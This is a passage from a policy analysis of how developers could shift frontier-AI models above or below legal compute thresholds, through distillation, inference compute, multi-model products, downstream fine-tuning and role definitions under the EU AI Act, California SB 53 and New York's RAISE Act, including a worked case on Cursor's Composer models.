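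New York's legislature passed a version of the first remedy in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of these, if its own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill defined distillation the same way but applied the $5 million condition to the developer instead of the distilled model.

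The clause applied narrowly because the act's duties fell only on "large developers", those that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. A large laboratory that kept its teacher model private and released a student would have had to publish a safety protocol for the student, keep records of its tests, and withhold the student if releasing it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

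Governor Hochul signed this text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In the accompanying memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of California's text and kept several of New York's provisions.

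S. 8828, signed in March 2026, replaces the entire original article, including its distillation clause. The new definitions do not mention distillation.

Law firms' accounts of the $5 million clause differ because the firms wrote at different times. On January 2, Jones Walker wrote in the National Law Review article *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the clause would survive alongside the new $500 million revenue test. Lawmakers introduced the amendment four days later. Alston & Bird also described the clause as law, but they were summarising the original act. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both give the new definition without the clause. Wiley's article, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out a week after the signing. Lawmakers most likely dropped the clause because California has no such clause and Hochul wanted the two laws to match.

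### Whether a student should inherit its teacher's duties

The main argument for a distillation clause is that distillation weakens the link between compute and capability that compute thresholds rely on. CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, warns that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models may quickly make training compute a poor proxy for risk. A clause like New York's would partly restore that link without lowering the threshold for everyone. Compliance would also be fairly cheap, since the companies covered would already have a safety protocol for the teacher model.

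The argument against it starts from the fact that the student is less capable than its teacher. In the example, the student has a twentieth of the teacher's active parameters and was trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if distillation gave the full tenfold saving, training an equally capable model without a teacher would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the American threshold. With a saving of 2.5 times, it would take about 1.1 × 10^25. So the EU may be missing a model that belongs in its upper tier, if only just, but New York's clause would have treated a considerably weaker model as a frontier model. A competitor that trained an equally capable model without a teacher would have had no obligations.

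The original act dealt with this by defining distillation to cover only students with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's. This made the clause fairer but much less certain. Nearly every student is worse than its teacher at something, so a developer would have had a strong incentive to argue that its model fell outside the definition. The definition also covered only "supervised" techniques and students smaller than the teacher. A developer could have tried to avoid it by making the student the same size as the teacher, or by using the teacher to grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning.

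The $5 million condition would have created another threshold to stay under. At 50 percent utilisation, training the example's student model takes about 2.5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2.50 an hour, that costs $6.3 million, so the clause applies. Cutting the training data by a quarter would lower the cost to $4.7 million. A 25 percent fall in the hourly price of chips would have the same effect without any change to the model.

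A regulator could avoid most of these problems by testing the student model and ignoring how the developer made it, but the developer would then no longer know its duties before it started training.

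## Moving compute to deployment and splitting a system into several models

A developer can also keep a model's training compute below a threshold and make up the lost ability afterwards, either by using more compute for each answer (inference compute) or by combining several models in one product. The thresholds don't count inference compute, and they apply to each model separately.

### How a finished model gains ability

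The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. A reasoning model breaks a problem into steps, identifies mistakes and tries other approaches. An answer 50 times longer takes roughly 50 times the compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some science and mathematics tests, a model that doesn't reason this way would need about ten times the training compute to do as well. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and the compute for that counts toward the training total, but the compute a model later uses to reason through its answers does not.

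A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of being correct, a hundred attempts have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the attempts are independent, and a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The correct answer must also be picked out from the rest. Tests can do this for a computer program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof. For an essay or a plan, another model usually chooses, and it can choose badly.

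Scaffolding, the software around the model, can provide web search, a place to run code, a memory, and a loop that keeps the model working until it finishes a task. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's capability lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model.

Using more compute at deployment can greatly improve a system's performance. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, and 3,055 when the same network played without searching. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Search is unusually effective in Go, though, because the game has clear rules and a clear winner.

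### What the laws count

Ansari compares the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The comparison leaves out South Korea's law, the American state laws and the federal FRONTIER bill, but their thresholds also count only training compute.

In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details the duties for models in the upper tier, and Ord notes that it requires their developers to account for inference. Developers whose models are below the threshold have no such duty.

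Inference compute can also become training compute. A developer could have a model use extra inference compute to produce long answers, distil them into a new model that does equally well without the extra compute, and then repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Ruiloba Portilla considers this loop potentially more worrying for compute thresholds than extra inference at deployment. However, the EU's rule on private synthetic data counts the compute used to generate those answers towards the new model's total.

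### How much training compute inference can replace

Most estimates of this tradeoff go back to a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results for each technique. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected a technique to reduce training compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) while increasing inference compute by somewhat more than one order of magnitude.

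| Estimate | Extra inference per request | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts, costly to check | 28 times | 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts, cheap to check | 1 million times | 1,000 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, general abilities | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
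| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14 times (in tokens) | 10 times |

Pistillo and Villalobos cite the 2023 study for their figures, but their range for mathematics and code includes larger savings than the study's own table, which lists a maximum of 1,000 times.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold. The numbers roughly follow a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the work, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so a 10,000-fold increase in inference is worth 2.8.

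Ord warns that current techniques often reach a plateau where extra compute no longer helps, and that getting past it takes substantial research and engineering. But the plateaus are coming at higher levels of compute. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off on public benchmark results. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the article gives 1.4. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so need fewer operations per token.

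The same data show plateaus in every half-year period, though newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching one. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one, which took nine times the training compute, scored higher throughout. It gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. The data are sparse and come mostly from science and other easily checked tasks. They also leave out repeated attempts, for which the 2023 study found the largest savings.

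A saving of one order of magnitude therefore has reasonable support, but a saving of three orders depends on answers being easy to check. A developer near a threshold needs a much smaller saving. The developer in the first section planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^24. If the GPQA ratio also holds for small changes, using about 25 percent more tokens per answer would make up the difference.

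### The cost of extra inference

A developer pays for training once but for inference on every request. The number of answers at which the extra inference has used up the saving is

N = training compute saved ÷ extra inference compute per answer

Suppose an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens and comes from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The table compares the developer just under the EU threshold with one that uses a tenth of the training compute and makes up for it with ten times the inference. The costs assume Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour and 50 percent utilisation.

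| | Just under the threshold | Far under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.9 × 10^24 instead of 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 instead of 5 × 10^25 |
| Training compute saved | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Extra inference per answer | 5 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Break-even | 42 billion answers | 25 billion answers |
| Cost of the extra inference up to break-even | About $3 million | About $63 million |

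Epoch AI cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, which is now out of date, the first developer would break even after 14 months and the second after eight. After that, avoiding the threshold uses more compute than it saves. But the first developer would lose only about $3 million for every further 42 billion answers, which may be less than the cost of the duties it avoids. The real loss would be somewhat higher, because inference usually runs at lower utilisation than training.

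The added cost of inference deters companies from making large cuts to training compute. Epoch AI calculates that a company using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same performance with 10 units for each, a fifth of the total. A company with many users therefore has a reason to train more. Developers seem to be doing this. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are getting smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by about 42 percent a year, which makes them cheaper to run. Inference capacity is also short. Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and a colleague estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

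The deterrent is weaker when only a few requests need the extra work. As Ord points out, a developer can use 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every request. If 1 percent of requests get the tenfold increase, the second developer breaks even after 2.5 trillion answers instead of 25 billion. Someone who wants help with a single dangerous project may not care about the cost per answer.

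### Several models in one product

A developer can train several smaller models instead of one large one, keep each below the threshold, and sell them as a single product. A router can send programming questions to one model and biology questions to another. Or one model can plan, another can carry out the steps and a third can check the results.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available language models and let them use one another's answers. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 at a lower inference cost. Harned considers it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a system. But AlpacaEval estimates which chatbot answers people would prefer, so its scores are weak evidence of dangerous abilities. The result also does not show models below the American threshold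 of 10^26 operations beating one above it, since Pistillo and Villalobos still knew of no model over that threshold at the end of 2024.

Developers normally train all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model together as one network, so the model has a single compute total. Joining separately trained models into one network doesn't keep their totals separate either, because of the European Commission's rule on reused weights. For that, the developer has to leave the models separate and let them exchange only their outputs.

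Splitting a system into several models reduces its performance. With a router, each request reaches only one of the smaller models, each of which had to learn ordinary language and reasoning from scratch. A specialist model may do well in its own field, but a single larger model would probably be better at tasks that combine several fields. A team of models can combine its members' abilities, but this requires running several models for one answer.

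### What counts as one model

The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to a "model". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls this wording reasonable when the Act was drafted but a liability now that "systems" and "agents" may be replacing models as significant sources of risk. The Commission's guidelines identify a model by its large pre-training run, which settles only some cases. Suppose a product contains three models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

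| How the three models are related | Training compute | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pre-training runs, joined by a router | 6 × 10^24 each | Below |
| The same product, if a regulator or court treats it as one model | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| Separate pre-training runs, weights combined in one network | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| One shared pre-training run of 5 × 10^24, then 10^24 of specialised training for each | 8 × 10^24 together | Below |

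In the last case, the three count as one model because they come from the same pre-training run, but the shared 5 × 10^24 presumably counts only once. The developer therefore gets three specialists and stays below the threshold even when all their training is added together. In the first case, the Commission would need to argue that three separately trained models are legally one, and its guidelines contain no such argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but this power applies to individual models, so it would have to show that at least one of the three was capable enough.

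In the United States, this would not change the outcome for the example, since even 1.8 × 10^25 is far below the 10^26 threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 partly addressed combinations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have treated a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative of that model. But this applied only if the original model was already over the threshold, so a group of smaller models would not have been covered.

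### Proposals to regulate inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the training total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP for inference, but the developer uses 10^15. They treat this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute, which brings the total to 10^26 FLOP. The increase is actually four orders of magnitude, but this need not change the total, because they also say that general abilities usually level off after two or three orders of magnitude of extra inference.

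They see two difficulties. Developers may find that much inference too expensive, in which case the rule is unnecessary. Inference can also replace so much training in mathematics and code that regulators would have to watch far smaller models, including hundreds trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Ord's more basic objection to counting inference at deployment is that it would regulate how people use dangerous objects, whereas present thresholds regulate the objects themselves. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another who chose a higher reasoning setting, and the developer couldn't know in advance which customers it would have.

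Ord suggests a two-part threshold instead. It would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. A developer could at least apply this test before release, though Ord concedes that it would be more complex and less clear-cut than the present rule. Since developers now routinely train their leading models to reason at length, the lower figure would probably become the real threshold for most of them. Ord's later version also gives the option of testing what a model can do with a large inference budget, which the EU AI Act would allow but SB 53 would not.

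Ansari rates twenty mechanisms that regulators could use to monitor and control inference in practice. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. For instance, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon record the tokens used for each request and can separate reasoning from the final answer. The rating means only that the technology exists, not that it is reliable enough for regulation. It also assumes that the company running the model cooperates. That is less of a problem with arbitrage than with evasion, but the regulator would still need a legal rule specifying which token counts matter.

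Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to monitor because people can run them on their own hardware, where no cloud provider records the tokens. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. In the earlier survey of hardware controls, Ansari notes that regulators can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation, but that this may become harder as the two grow more alike.

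## Building on another company's base model

Companies can also divide the training compute behind a product between them. A downstream modifier takes a base model that someone else trained and trains it further, often for a particular use. Lawmakers have to decide whether the modifier takes on a developer's duties, and whether the compute used to train the base model counts toward the modifier's total.

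### The one-third rule

The AI Act acknowledges that companies may modify a general-purpose model into a new one but, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, doesn't settle who is then responsible. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

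The AI Office's draft used a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission preferred a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

A modifier that doesn't know the base model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a fixed limit instead. That limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the base is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) if it isn't. The fixed limit can be far stricter than the ordinary one. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary limit is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22.

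Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the base model's compute, and some reason to estimate high. If a company adds 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to a base of 5 × 10^25, the true share is 36 percent. If it estimates the base at 5.5 × 10^25, well within the Commission's 30 percent margin of error, the calculated share falls to 32.7 percent, which is under the limit.

A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold with an ordinary base model has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used. If the base is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

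Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a company below it as a provider if the model had changed enough. But according to its FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so a company at 30 percent can probably be fairly confident that it won't be treated as one.

### A large modification below the limit

Suppose a company adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The addition is 30 percent of the original compute, so the company is not a provider. If it had used the same compute to train a model from scratch, it would have exceeded the EU threshold and had the full set of duties.

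The Commission argues that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its own risk assessment. This is plausible for routine fine-tuning, but less convincing for a training run above the size at which a new model is presumed dangerous, especially if the modifier focuses it on one sensitive field.

The rule also gives modifiers an incentive to choose a large base model. A company that plans to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for its modification is a provider if the base model was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP but not if it was trained with 5 × 10^25, even though the larger base probably gives the company a more capable model. That model may also cost more to run.

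### Chains of modifications

If four companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they receive, the total grows by a factor of 1.3^4, or about 2.9.

| Modifier | Compute added | New total | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 1.95 × 10^25 | 8.45 × 10^25 | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 2.54 × 10^25 | 1.10 × 10^26 | 30% | 51% |
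| Fourth | 3.30 × 10^25 | 1.43 × 10^26 | 30% | 66% |

The Commission doesn't define the "original model" in a chain. If the term means the model each company received, none of the four is a provider. If it means the model at the start of the chain, the last three are.

The Commission's reasoning favours measuring against the first model in the chain. Its limit rises with the size of the base model because larger models need more compute for the same change. Each modification adds training but may not add parameters, so there is little reason for the limit to rise. But the guidelines count the compute behind reused weights as part of a model's total, which makes it natural to treat the latest version as the original. A modifier may also know nothing about earlier versions.

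Neither reading covers a case where four companies in turn each add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total more than doubles, from 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, yet no company adds more than 30 percent of the compute used to train any version. To catch this, the Commission would have to add the modifications together and then decide whether the last company should be responsible for all of them.

A deliberate chain would be hard to organise. At the chip prices used earlier, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, and each company would have to hand its improved model to the next. Chains are more likely to form without any plan, as companies build on one another's open-weight releases.

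### The original developer's position

The developer of the base model cannot use the one-third rule, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. All later training by the developer, or by another company on its behalf, counts toward the same model.

This matters most for a base model just under the EU threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2.7 × 10^24, the total is 1.17 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If an independent company makes the same addition, it has added only 30 percent of the original compute, so it is not a provider. The original developer's model is still at 9 × 10^24 and the modified model is over the threshold, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has to notify.

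Paying a contractor to do the extra training would not work, since the contractor would be acting on the developer's behalf. In doubtful cases, the European Commission looks at factors such as who controls the model's weights. The arrangement works only if the modifier is independent, in which case the developer gives up control of the improved model.

### Other places to draw the line

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a limit of 15 percent, intended to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model, using the 2022 Chinchilla study of how performance improves with compute. They take a model's test loss, its error in predicting text, to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Chance variation in the loss is about 1 percent, so they require a fall of 2 percent to be 95 percent certain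 of a real improvement. The compute must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up. The figure is probably too low, because the exponent in the Chinchilla study applies only to the part of the loss that more training can remove. A 2 percent fall in the whole loss would take considerably more compute. The limit also marks a detectable improvement, which is not necessarily a dangerous one. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute.

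Under the proposed American limit, fine-tuning above 15 percent, whether in one round or several, would count toward the model's total compute, and smaller amounts would not. The EU instead uses its limit to determine who is responsible.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning would have created a new covered model only if the base model was itself covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That fixed compute threshold is about 30 percent of the training compute of a base model just above 10^26 operations, close to the EU's figure, but 3 percent for a base model trained with 10^27.

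None of these limits would cover a company that uses very little compute to remove a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In another experiment it cites, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened the safeguards by accident.

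Williams and colleagues compare three policies. Regulators could impose duties directly on modifiers, but there are thousands of them, and the burden would fall hardest on small firms. Regulators could instead require the original developers to guard against risky modifications, though many of the measures, such as monitoring and withdrawing access, are impractical once anyone can download the weights. Or they could rely on voluntary guidance and on lawsuits after harm occurs, but plaintiffs would struggle to prove what the developer did wrong.

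Regulating only the original developer also invites arbitrage. For example, a developer barred from training on certain data could create a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. One proposal is to place responsibility on whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work, which is broader than the Commission's test of whether someone acts on the provider's behalf.

They recommend starting with guidance and duties on original developers, and regulating some modifiers directly only if needed. Direct regulation would apply only if the base model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe the risk might now be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability at high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute. They suggest starting with a high compute limit,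 such as 10 percent of the threshold that brings base models under regulation. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

| Rule | Limit for a base of 5 × 10^25 | Limit for a base of 2 × 10^26 | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | Modifier becomes a provider |
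| Pistillo and Villalobos | 7.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | Fine-tuning counts toward the threshold |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None, as the base is not covered | 3 × 10^25 | Creates a new covered model |
| Williams and colleagues, with the EU's upper threshold | 10^24 | 10^24 | One sign of unacceptable risk |

Of the four proposals, only the one from Williams and colleagues directly addresses the removal of safeguards. Its weakness is that it applies only when the base model is already regulated. A company could extensively train a base model that falls just below the threshold and stay outside the scheme, unless the law treated that company as an original developer.

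### Whose compute counts in California

California's SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and a start-up adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. This is above the law's threshold, although neither company exceeded it alone.

Two definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) matter for a start-up that builds on another company's base model. The bill counts the compute for a frontier model as the original training run plus any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold.

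| Reading | Is the new model a frontier model? | Is the start-up a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| All compute behind the model counts, whoever used it | Yes | Yes |
| All compute counts for the model, but only the start-up's own counts for its status | Yes | No |
| Only the start-up's own compute counts for both | No | No |

Under either of the last two readings, nobody has a frontier developer's duties for the new model.

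In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the statute seems to include the base model's compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative, without distinguishing between one company's training and another's. That paper and *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, both define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model or started to. They leave out the condition that could exempt the start-up, which concerns the compute the developer used.

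That condition makes the narrower view of the start-up's status more persuasive. If the base model's compute counted as the start-up's own, the condition would add nothing, because anyone who trained a frontier model would meet it automatically. Courts usually try to give every clause some effect. The reference to a preceding model still has a purpose on the narrower view, because it stops a developer from splitting its own training into stages. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. However, the condition refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which expressly includes the original training run.

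Curl sees problems both with counting the base model's training compute toward a company's total and with leaving it out. If it counts, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, for customer service. Airbnb might not know this had happened, since Alibaba didn't disclose Qwen's training compute. If only a company's own compute counts, AI application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models with little oversight. Curl would count all the compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business, and expects New York to face the same question.

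Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could make this change, but according to Goodwin the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation when they narrowed the bill. That leaves the legislature, or a court in an enforcement case, to make the change.

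### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, an American maker of AI coding software, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users soon found references in it to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built on Kimi and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot said the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

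In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the same base model. According to the company's product page, *Composer*, Cursor accounted for 85 percent of the new model's compute.

On these figures, Cursor used three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. The EU's limit is one-third of the base model's compute. Cursor may not have counted compute exactly as the European Commission does, but its figure for Composer 2.5 would have to be 17 times too high for the model to fall below the limit. In 2025, the Commission wrote that few modifications might meet its criterion at the time.

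Composer 2.5's total training compute can be estimated from Kimi's design. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Kimi's size as 32 billion active parameters, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart attributes 7.5 percent of the compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5 percent to K2.5. If K2's 3 × 10^24 FLOP is 7.5 percent, the implied total is about 4 × 10^25, of which Cursor used 3.4 × 10^25. Even if the 3 × 10^24 were the entire 15 percent, the total would be 2 × 10^25. Synopticon Research estimates the older Composer 2 at 1.4 to 1.9 × 10^25.

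All these estimates are above the EU threshold and below California's. If Cursor offers Composer 2.5 in the EU and the model counts as general-purpose, Cursor would be its provider, and the Commission would presume systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 itself, at roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would be below the EU threshold. Composer 2.5 is not a frontier model under SB 53, because even the combined compute is too low. The same is true under the New York, Illinois and South Korean laws.

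Cursor has since moved toward the American threshold. With SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, it announced a model trained from scratch with ten times the total compute, or 2 to 4 × 10^26 operations on these estimates. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), so SpaceX's revenue now also counts toward California's $500 million test.

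Cursor seems more likely to have chosen a Chinese base model to save money than to avoid regulation. The company advertises Composer mainly on price, and building on Kimi would not have kept it out of the EU's upper tier.

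## Role, release and company-size definitions

A developer can also change its legal duties by reorganising its business, without changing its model. AI laws impose duties on companies in certain roles, for models that reach certain markets, and sometimes only on companies above a certain size. A contract, a licence condition or a sale of shares can change a company's role, the markets its model reaches, or its size.

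### Providers, deployers and the companies between them

Most duties in the EU AI Act fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work and has fewer duties. *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the Act's definitions of the roles in between. An importer is an EU company that brings in a system bearing a non-EU company's name. A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products, importers and distributors mainly have to check that the provider has met its own duties.

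A provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the representative can submit notifications and incident reports for the provider. The developer remains the provider, so it can't escape its duties by appointing a small European firm.

A company also can't avoid being a model's provider by letting a customer put its own brand on the product. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a company supplying a model to an EU business for the first time is the provider of that model, and the business that builds the model into a product is the provider of the resulting system. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium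 itself. A consortium with few assets of its own would be a convenient provider for its members, though the Commission decides case by case.

The EU AI Act's legal roles don't match how the industry divides its work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the supply chain into foundation-model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for fine-tuners or integrators, so each has to work out whether it is a provider. For fine-tuners of general-purpose models, that usually depends on the one-third rule.

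American frontier laws give nearly all their duties to the developer and have no deployer role, but they do define deployment. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore give selected customers early access under an "evaluation" agreement and delay the transparency report required at deployment. The evaluation claim would be harder to defend if those customers were paying to use the model for ordinary work. The federal FRONTIER bill contains the same exception.

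The Future of Privacy Forum notes that other state laws give duties to both developers and deployers, for instance when an employer uses an AI system in personnel decisions. A company that both builds and uses such a system has little to gain by calling itself only a developer or only a deployer, but when one company builds the system and another uses it, they can argue about which of them did what.

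### How Article 25 reassigns the provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of somebody else's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the new one by supplying information and technical access.

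If a company only rebrands a system, a contract can leave the duties with the original provider. Article 25 does not allow this when a company modifies the system or changes its purpose. In those cases, the companies can agree on who does the work and who pays for any damage, but the regulator will still hold the new provider responsible.

The definition of "substantial modification" leaves some room for arbitrage. It covers only changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. This gives providers a reason to describe their future changes broadly. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the description in advance.

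A chain of companies can also leave the duties with the company least able to carry them out. Suppose a software company sells a general office assistant under terms that prohibit customers from turning it into a high-risk system. A reseller puts its own brand on it, and an employer then uses it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

| Company | What it can argue | Position under Article 25 |
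|---|---|---|
| Software company | It sold an ordinary assistant and ruled out high-risk use | Not the provider of the hiring system, and no duty to hand over documentation |
| Reseller | It rebranded a system that was not high-risk | Not the provider, unless it promoted the assistant for hiring |
| Employer | It bought a finished product and changed no code | Provider, because it changed the purpose |

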